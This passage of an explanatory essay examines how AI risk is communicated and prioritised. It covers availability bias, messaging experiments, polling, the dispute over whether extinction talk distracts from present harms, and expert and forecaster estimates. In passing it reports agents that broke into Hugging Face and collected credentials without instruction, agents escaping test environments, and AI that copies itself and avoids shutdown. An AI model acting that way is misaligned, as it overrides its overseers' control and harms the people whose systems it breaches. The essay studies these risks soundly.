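Some campaigners now plan to use availability on purpose, including Trippenbach and Scala of the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they and their colleagues (2025) take existential risk seriously but think that talking about it has failed to mobilise the public. They recommend talking about concrete, present-day harms, such as the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager whose conversations with an AI led to a lawsuit. They acknowledge that availability can lead people to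 overestimate how common such deaths are, but regard the stories as useful for raising the political importance of AI however common the deaths are.

Some people worried about AI catastrophe want to use vivid present-day cases to win support for regulation. They are very close to what Kuran and Sunstein meant by availability entrepreneurs. Their strategy also complicates the usual charge that such cases distract from catastrophe.

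In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

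The results show which messages people found compelling, not which risks they thought likely. A person might believe that extinction is quite possible and still find a message about their children more moving. The researchers did not check whether anyone later signed a petition or wrote to a politician, and in focus groups people rarely connected their worries about work with political action. Each theme was also represented by only three messages, a small enough sample that one badly received message about an AI therapist considerably lowered the average for mental health.

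Personal stories can make a distant risk feel closer. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) reports two experiments with a system that helps people write about how an event might affect their own lives. The participant gives some personal details, and an AI model writes a suitable opening. The participant then continues the story, accepting or rejecting the model's suggestions.

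The first experiment had 1,007 participants and concerned cuts to science funding, which in the story caused a 14-month wait for a specialist doctor. The second had 894 participants and concerned a cyber-attack on satellites. In each experiment, some participants instead read an expert's story on the same subject, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

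People who wrote about the risk felt closer to it than those who read the expert's story, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary, and these differences are modest. The differences between people who wrote about the risk and people who wrote about something unrelated were larger, at 0.80 for science funding and 0.90 for satellites.

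The effects on participants' policy views were less consistent. Writing about a satellite attack increased support for protecting satellites by 0.54 standard deviations compared with reading the expert's story. In the science experiment, the same comparison showed an increase of only 0.16 in support for science funding, and support did not clearly differ from that of people who had written about something else. The effect in that experiment was almost entirely among people who had known little about the subject.

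Ashkinaze and colleagues changed their questions between the experiments, so the choice of subject may not be the only reason for the difference. They also didn't study AI risk. If their results apply to it, spending a few minutes writing a story could make either a machine takeover or a wrongful refusal of benefits feel much more personal, and might win support for action from people new to the subject. That support would be poor evidence about either risk, since the story's details are invented and a campaigner could make an attack with a one-in-a-million chance feel as close as one with a one-in-ten chance.

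### Public opinion after the incidents of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 and the warnings that followed were a natural test of availability. If memorable events strongly affect people's views, Americans should have become more worried about AI over the summer. The best comparison is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, which found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The pollsters described this as "little changed" from their March poll.

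This is weak evidence that the incidents made little difference. Some people may not have heard about them, and those who had might reasonably have seen no connection between an attack on a technology company and their daily lives. A question about catastrophe would be a better test. The September poll included one, and 73% of people were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, but there seems to be no earlier result for the same question to compare it with.

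Differences between polls are weak evidence that concern has increased. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in various polls up to 2025, around 60% of people were concerned about loss of control of AI. This is well below the 73% concerned about a threat to human survival, but the questions were different and the polls did not all cover the same countries. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, warns that small changes in wording can shift answers substantially. In a Pew Research Center survey that offered a neutral option, 37% of people chose it, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% were more excited than concerned.

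Other polls from the autumn measured how negative people were, but not whether they had changed their minds. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported that 64% thought so in an October poll. Later that month, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported another negative majority. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

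The September poll also found that 52% of people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. So the summer's most memorable AI story, in which agents attacked a company without being told to, had not made autonomous agents the greater worry for most people, though it could have raised the 33% figure from a lower level. Pollsters who repeat these questions after the next major incident will have a baseline, and they could learn more by also asking people whether they had heard about the incident.

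## Whether concern for one risk takes away from the other

Many people who put present-day harms first also believe that talk of extinction makes those harms worse by drawing attention away from them. In a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, the editors of the journal *Nature* made this case and told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If they are right, even a sincere and well-argued warning about extinction does some harm.

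The editors' claim implies that people would have done more about biased algorithms if they had heard less about extinction. Showing that extinction gets a lot of attention does not prove this, because the attention could have come from other topics. A newspaper that makes room for a story about rogue AI might drop one about a new phone and keep one about a biased algorithm in a welfare office.

People who call the risk of extinction a distraction may also mean different things. They may mean that individuals who hear about it worry less about discrimination, that journalists and researchers discuss discrimination less, or that governments and donors spend less on preventing discrimination and legislatures pass fewer laws against it. One of these could happen without the others. For example, voters could worry about discrimination as much as ever while their government closes the team that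 tests for it.

### Whether headlines about extinction reduce other worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such distraction occurs in individuals, using three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered their hypotheses and methods for all three.

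Hoes and Gilardi showed participants either five headlines, each with a short opening text, or no headlines. Each participant's headlines covered only one topic, which was AI as a threat to humanity's existence, immediate harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in style or political slant would not affect the answers.

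In February, participants rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in May they asked about likelihood (within ten years) and impact separately. In June they asked all three questions.

These are the main effects of the extinction headlines. The P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they were testing 69 hypotheses.

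| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
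| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If extinction headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings of those harms should have fallen. Six of the seven ratings rose, although only one of the increases was clearly more than chance. The rating for impact fell in May, but the result just missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05 and did not recur in the larger June experiment. The May fall may have occurred because a biased algorithm seems less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. The June figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely.

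The June participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the two as roughly equal in impact, which is strange if they were imagining human extinction.

This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make people care less about discrimination, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of such headlines. The ratings also don't measure priorities very well, because participants could give every risk a high score. In the first two experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank outcomes and to say whether they would sign a petition, but they base their article's conclusion on the ratings.

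Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. The experiments don't show whether this holds for the public agenda, funding and law, because the people who control these face a limit. For example, a minister with time for one AI bill has to choose what goes in it, even though a survey participant can worry about two things at once.

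Arvind Narayanan, who calls AI a "normal" technology, said after the study appeared that he had been wrong to think concern for one risk distracts from the other, and that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He no longer believed this happened in public policy either, because he had seen campaigners for AI safety and AI ethics benefit from each other's efforts even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

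Concern about immediate harms could also distract from longer-term risks. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) mentions the COVID-19 pandemic as an urgent problem that may have drawn attention from slower ones, such as climate change and the spread of nuclear weapons. A scandal about a benefits algorithm could similarly draw attention from work on loss of control. Hoes and Gilardi's article concentrates on how extinction headlines affect other worries, so it does not settle whether this happens.

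### The public agenda

Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues argue in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) that talk of catastrophe has made documented harms less visible to policymakers. They reviewed 167 papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, and sorted the risks and harms into 14 categories. By contrast, they thought, Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and the G7's Hiroshima process on AI concentrated on technical safety and catastrophe. They call this difference a "visibility gap".

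Part of their argument is that some harms are hard to see unless somebody looks for them. A model's electricity use is fairly easy to measure, but it is much harder to find out how a distant contractor treats the people who label its training data. If officials spend their time on catastrophe, nobody may look for these less visible harms.

Existential risk did get more attention at the summit, where three of the four roundtables on risks covered related subjects. But Domínguez Hernández and colleagues did not measure whether discrimination had received more attention before, or would have received more otherwise. Swoboda and colleagues think an international meeting will naturally choose global dangers, just as climate summits discuss global warming rather than local habitat loss. Their argument is only partly convincing, because discrimination can also be a global problem when companies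 sell the same biased software in many countries.

The House of Lords called fears that AI threatens human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

News coverage gives little support to the idea of a fixed supply of attention. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) examined 400 sentences from news articles that used the language of danger, half from before ChatGPT's release and half from after. Two people classified the sentences separately, and the share presenting AI as the source of danger rose from 35% to 64% by one person's count and from 31% to 67.5% by the other's, mainly because more sentences described specific harms such as fraud. The share describing vague or very broad threats also roughly doubled, to about 30%.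 Worries about specific and general dangers therefore grew together, while fewer sentences presented AI as neutral or as a protection against danger.

Papers on AI safety multiplied without an overall decline in ethics papers. By Silva's count, ethics papers at ten conferences rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and stayed at roughly 5% to 7% of the total. At the conferences on machine learning and language processing, however, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2% in 2025, when safety papers made up 6.4%. These are the largest conferences, and the ones where people who build AI systems are most likely to come across work on discrimination.

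Even there, fear of catastrophe may not be the main cause. Silva found that 72% of safety papers were about working out what happens inside models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. Only 28 of 2,182 were mainly about controlling untrustworthy models, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Fear of catastrophe may have indirectly motivated many of the others. But companies also want models that follow instructions and resist attack, and would presumably pay for much of this research even if nobody feared extinction.

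None of these counts shows what would have happened otherwise. Ethics research might have grown even faster if safety had attracted fewer young researchers, or more slowly if the alarm of 2023 had not made AI's dangers a popular subject.

### Money and law

Swoboda and colleagues broke the distraction argument into four claims: that talk of existential risk increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, allows companies to steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. For each claim, they asked whether the effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would take anything away from work on present harms.

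Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while warnings about extinction were spreading. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the growth than the warnings are, since it could have caused both the investment and the fear. They also point out that some of the extra money could pay for work on present harms.

They found the argument largely unsupported. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter, so they are not neutral, and some of their evidence is anecdotal. For example, they cite Google's chief executive calling the biased output of its image generator "unacceptable" as evidence that companies still care about present harms. But a company may well say that about an embarrassing product while lobbying against a discrimination law.

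Some evidence on attention and funding comes from an analysis of public data from 2023. In most cases, Google searches for prominent AI ethics researchers and organisations were at least as common after that spring's burst of extinction coverage as before it. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, and searches about copyright fell by about the same amount. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The analyst, who works in AI governance and is closer to the catastrophe-focused side, admitted that other influences on searches could easily have distorted these figures.

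The same analysis also covered grants. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. It also gave DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, $1.1 million over two years, up from an earlier $1 million over three. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. These grants show that funding did not collapse immediately, but foundations plan far ahead, so a few grants from one year are weak evidence about funding in 2026. A proper test would need yearly figures from the same donors for both kinds of work, which nobody seems to have compiled.

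The legal evidence is also rather old. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, although Biden issued it only months after the statement on extinction. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues reasonably took this as a sign that concern about catastrophe had not crowded out other concerns. But Silva cites announcements by the governors of California and New York in 2025 as evidence that politicians have since turned towards catastrophic risk. Even so, a new law on catastrophe doesn't prove that a law on discrimination failed because of it. Showing that would require following particular bills and finding out why legislators dropped them.

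Probably the clearest case of one risk replacing another came in 2025, when the British government ended its AI institute's work on bias. But the institute kept working on fraud and abuse images, so this did not simply replace work on present harms with work on extinction. The government may also have wanted to avoid an argument about free speech.

A law prompted by fear of extinction could also cover only the most advanced models but not a welfare office's scoring software. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) suggests this would suit companies. But a legislature could regulate the software in a separate law.

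### How present harms could lead to catastrophe

Some researchers deny that the two concerns compete. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should not draw a sharp boundary between catastrophic risks and others. The best reason for this view is that present harms could make a catastrophe more likely, so preventing them would reduce both risks.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen use the idea of an existential risk factor, something that might not destroy humanity itself but makes such a disaster more likely or harder to handle. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could lead countries to use nuclear weapons or develop worse ones. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI systems already in use in 2022 could also be risk factors, even if no one builds a machine as intelligent as a person.

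They describe several ways this could happen. Social media companies use AI to choose posts that hold people's attention, and posts that make people angry do this well. The public becomes more polarised, politicians find it harder to compromise, and governments fail to pass laws against serious dangers. False claims about vaccines spread in the same way during the COVID-19 pandemic, and could kill far more people in a deadlier one. Rivalry over AI could lead states to neglect safety or bring them closer to nuclear war. Surveillance could help a dictatorship last indefinitely, which counts as an existential catastrophe under their definition, even if most people survive.

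If polarisation raised the chance of extinction by one in a million, it would cause 8,000 expected deaths, on top of any direct harm. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give no probabilities, and the later steps are much less certain than the first ones. Researchers have documented false claims on social media, but nobody has shown how much such claims change the chance of a nuclear war.

Kasirzadeh (2024) suggests in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that present harms could themselves add up to a catastrophe. Most accounts of extinction from AI involve a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing resources and killing anyone who might stop it. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller failures gradually weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

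Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and household devices give criminals a way into important networks. Few people trust their governments, which watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyber-attack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people believe false stories about who is to blame. Governments can't cooperate, and regional conflicts become larger wars.

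One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a crisis can spread fast, but it is a poor example of permanent collapse, since economies recovered. Another objection is that nobody could predict how so many small harms would interact. Kasirzadeh sees this as a reason to monitor them and to test the idea with simulations. The specific scenario is unlikely because it needs many things to go wrong together, although other combinations could have a similar result.

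The idea of accumulative risk justifies work on some present harms much better than others. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not all social risks could have existential consequences. Disinformation, insecure software and mass surveillance plausibly could. It is much harder to see how a hospital algorithm that overlooks sick Black patients would contribute to the end of civilisation, except perhaps by slightly reducing trust in institutions. The algorithm should be fixed because patients need care, but someone who cared about present harms only as causes of catastrophe would probably give it the lowest priority.

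### Policies that serve both sides

Even when one harm doesn't cause the other, the same policy may help with both. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* compared 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety and found shared interests in audits, better benchmarks, privacy, preventing misuse and explaining how models reach their answers. Yet about 95% of the papers did not seriously engage with the other field, and 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never mentioned it.

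An independent auditor with proper access to a model could test whether it rates job applicants differently by race and whether it helps people make weapons. A duty to report serious incidents could cover wrongful benefit decisions and agents that escape their test environments. It might have revealed the early warning signs at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. Legal protection for whistleblowers would help an employee who knows about either kind of danger.

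Kasirzadeh proposes combining two kinds of oversight. Separate bodies would monitor AI's effects in particular sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for problems that could spread between banks. A central authority would oversee the most advanced AI development and respond quickly to emergencies. The sector bodies would find many present harms, and their data might also give early warning of an accumulative catastrophe.

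The two sides can also help each other politically. If the kind of campaigns Trippenbach and colleagues recommend, about jobs and children, led to a new law, that law could also require companies to test for dangerous capabilities.

Even when a law requires audits, the number of auditors is limited. A discrimination audit needs records of real decisions and people who understand employment or benefits law, while a test for biological weapons needs biologists and a secure laboratory. *Bridging the Gap* describes attention, preparedness and funding as scarce resources that the two fields compete for, though it recommends working together on shared problems.

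Some measures help with only one of the risks. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which might make a model fairer but do nothing to prevent an existential catastrophe. Other measures could reduce one risk but increase the other. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, lets outside researchers check it for bias but also lets others remove its safeguards.

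Combining the two concerns in one law can also make it harder to pass. A bill that covers discrimination and catastrophic risk could attract supporters of either part, but it could also fail because opponents of either part vote against it.

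## How expert estimates differ, and why

Anyone dividing a limited number of auditors and biologists between AI risks needs to know roughly how large each risk is. There is no base rate for AI catastrophe, so they usually have to ask experts, whose estimates differ widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who puts it below 1%. People call this number P(doom), which *AI Risks* (Clark Center Forum, 2026) describes as the chance that AI will lead to an extinction-level event.

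Expert estimates differ partly because survey questions cover different outcomes. Experts may also differ in how much they know and how they think AI would cause harm, and surveys may reach different kinds of people.

### Twenty-four risks on one scale

Most surveys ask about AI as a whole, which makes it hard to compare concern about bias with concern about catastrophe. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 separate risks, including discrimination, fraud, cyberattacks and AI that pursues its own goals. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

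According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications. They included university researchers, government policymakers and staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes. Each person rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 163 people were eligible to rate AI's lack of transparency but only 34 to rate environmental harm.

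For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely each level was by 2030. An expert who gave 10 points to the top level was putting the chance of catastrophe at 10%. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, three of which are shown here:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Unequal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to noticeable bias |
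| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Systemic oppression at global scale |

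MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts that when several kinds of harm were possible, they should use the highest level that any one of them reached. "Catastrophic" therefore includes a loss of more than $100 billion in which nobody dies.

These five risks had the highest average severity on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). "Business as usual" assumes that nobody makes extra efforts to reduce AI risks, and the last column assumes "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

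| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

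"Dangerous capabilities" means the ability of AI systems to do things like deceive people, design weapons, hack computers or copy themselves, whether or not anyone intends the harm. The order of the five risks means little, since their average severities differ by only 0.05. Even the intervals for dangerous capabilities and false information overlap slightly. The intervals measure only how much the experts' estimates varied, so they don't account for the possibility that all the experts are wrong in the same direction.

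The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Adding these chances together would be a mistake, because one disaster could belong to several categories. A cyberattack by an AI system might count as a dangerous capability, a weapon and a result of competition.

The risks that stayed above 10% with pragmatic efforts include concerns from both sides of the priority dispute. Weapons and dangerous capabilities, which catastrophe-focused researchers usually worry about, were among them, but so were environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). AI misalignment, the risk closest to a machine takeover, fell to 9%.

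### How discrimination scored

Unfair discrimination was not among the five most severe risks, so its average severity was at most 3.44. Saeri and colleagues show its chance of catastrophe in a chart but do not give the figure in the main text. They do say there that the chance stayed above 5% for all 24 risks, even with pragmatic efforts.

A chance of more than 5% for catastrophic discrimination seems high if catastrophe has to mean oppression across the whole world, but it is easier to understand if some experts were thinking of money. One wrote that biased decisions in hiring, insurance and lending would surely cost more than $2 billion a year, and that it would be hard to keep the cost below $20 billion with pragmatic measures. At $20 billion a year, the total would reach the catastrophic threshold of $100 billion in five years. Another expert gave 70 of 100 points to "substantial" and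 30 to "severe", leaving none for catastrophe. The two may well have expected the same amount of discrimination but scored it differently.

Known cases are also hard to place on the scale. The Dutch childcare-benefits affair would probably count as "substantial" if classed as institutionalised discrimination. But if 10,000 of the 26,000 wrongly accused parents each lost €10,000, the total would be €100 million, enough to count as "severe".

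The scale does not specify whether experts should count all deaths or only those that a realistic alternative would prevent. One expert raised this problem using the example of a formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. The formula works less well for some groups of patients, so some people who need a transplant may not get one. The expert supposed that this causes dozens to hundreds of deaths a year. But if the alternative is an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance would not cover, abandoning the formula might not save them.

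### A catastrophe of money and a catastrophe of lives

Treating $100 billion as equal to a million deaths implies that a life is worth $100,000. American regulators typically value preventing a death at more than $10 million. By their standard, $100 billion equals fewer than 10,000 deaths, about a hundredth of the study's threshold for physical harm.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because damage from some risks already exceeds that amount each year. So for risks like cybercrime, a large increase in the damage that already occurs may be enough to count as a financial catastrophe.

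The top level also covers outcomes as different as a $100 billion loss, a million deaths and human extinction. The 21.5% figure for dangerous capabilities could consist almost entirely of expensive cyberattacks, or it could include a sizeable chance of extinction. Multiplying it by 8 billion lives to estimate expected deaths would be a serious misuse of the figure.

Average severity scores can also hide large differences in expected harm. A risk certain to be "severe" scores 4, and so does one with an even chance of being "substantial" or "catastrophic". The second risk could have far larger expected harm, because each level covers harms many times greater than the one below. The averages are reasonable for a rough ranking but not for deciding how much more to spend on one risk than another. Saeri and colleagues also did not ask which risks would be cheapest or easiest to reduce.

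The experts agreed more about who should act than about how severe the risks were. They rated users and the affected public as the most vulnerable to almost every risk, and developers of general-purpose AI and governments as the most responsible for addressing it. Their sharpest disagreement about severity was over how likely the worst outcomes were.

### Two signs of possible bias

Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts to choose the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by concentration of power (23.5%). Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, came eighth but ranked 20th by severity.

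Availability could explain this difference. The survey began weeks after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over his suicide, and experts may have had such cases in mind. Saeri and colleagues suggest that availability may especially affect how experts judge risks outside their own field. That could apply here, because every respondent could choose overreliance as a top concern, but only those who claimed expertise in it rated its severity.

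Another possible explanation is that none of the severity scale's ten kinds of harm covers loneliness or dependence. Someone who gives up their friends for a chatbot may suffer no injury, financial loss or breach of privacy, so even a million such cases would be hard to score. Experts who worried about overreliance may have been responding to a real harm that the scale didn't measure. The study's data are public, so researchers could compare the 111 people who claimed expertise in overreliance with everyone else. If the others were much more likely to choose overreliance, availability would be the better explanation.

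The second sign of bias is in the severity ratings themselves. Saeri and colleagues remark that people may find it easier to imagine security harms reaching the thresholds than gradual social and economic changes doing so. People can picture a single cyberattack shutting down several countries' power grids, but lower wages could cost just as much over five years without a recognisable disaster. Availability could therefore have raised the ratings for weapons and cyberattacks relative to those for inequality.

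The size of this effect is unclear. Inequality and environmental harm still scored fairly high, so the experts could imagine some gradual catastrophes.

### Forecasters' much lower figures

People with a record of accurate forecasting give much lower estimates. Ezra Karger and colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, people who had done unusually well at predicting events over months or a few years, and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other risks. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, with prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations.

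Another useful comparison comes from a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, quote a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. (The median is the middle answer, so a few very high estimates raise it much less than they raise the mean.)

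| Group | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi experts, 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.35% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.01% (median) |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 3% (median) |
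| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe, permanent loss of power | None | 5% (median) |

The tournament's threshold is the death of 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. That is 800 times the Delphi study's death threshold, and unlike in the Delphi study, financial losses can't meet it instead. Stricter definitions can therefore explain much of the gap, but not all of it.

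The Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the tournament AI experts' estimate for 2030. Judging by the 2023 survey, reporting means instead of medians might account for a factor of three. The remaining factor of about 20 would come from the looser definition, three more years of AI progress, and differences between the two groups of experts. The definition probably matters most, because a $100 billion loss is much more likely than 800 million deaths.

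But superforecasters and AI experts in the tournament used the same definition, and their estimates still differed by a factor of 35. For extinction by 2100, their estimates differed by a factor of eight. After months of argument, their estimates had barely converged, and the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk.

Saeri and colleagues say their results are broadly consistent with forecasting websites "within an order of magnitude", which is a loose test, since estimates of 2% and 20% would pass it. The forecasting question they cite also concerns 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, while their own threshold for deaths is one million.

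The superforecasters' record is a reason to take their low numbers seriously, but it was built on questions that resolved fairly soon. On AI their record is poor. They gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters may still be right about extinction, because AI could improve faster than they expected without killing everyone. When Karger and colleagues scored the short-term forecasts, the more accurate forecasters did not have systematically different views on long-term risk.

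The tournament also ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its estimates are old. More recent surveys are hard to compare with it. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That finding measures support for a policy, not how likely the researchers think a catastrophe is. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% might want a slowdown, while one who puts it at 20% might oppose one because they expect less careful rivals to continue.

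### Two months of trying to agree

The tournament had many questions and participants, so its superforecasters may not have had time to understand the case for worrying about AI. In 2023, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues tested this with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. They recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The two groups spent about two months reading, debating and revising their forecasts. The results were published in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

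Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. After discussion, the concerned group's median estimate fell from about 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from about 0.1% to 0.12%. The two medians still differed by a factor of more than 150.

Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was a report by an independent evaluator that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected that learning whether such a report had appeared would close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20. Misunderstandings and different forecasts for the next few years explained little of the disagreement. The groups differed more over what would happen later, and over how strong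 the evidence should be to justify believing in such an unusual event.

The two groups were much closer on a broader question. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Many sceptics evidently thought AI could do serious harm, but expected that harm to take longer or to fall short of a permanent catastrophe.

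The project included only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, so it cannot show how common either view is. But it is good evidence that some informed people disagree for reasons that more discussion will not remove. Rosenberg and colleagues could learn a lot by questioning the same people again now. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did some of what the participants had described, such as collecting access and credentials, though OpenAI stopped them.

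### Do sceptics know less about AI safety?

Some catastrophe-focused researchers think many AI experts are unworried because they have never studied the arguments. Field surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students about their beliefs and their knowledge of safety research. Many knew little about it. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on.

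People who knew the safety concepts were less likely to hold reassuring beliefs. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those less familiar with the concept.

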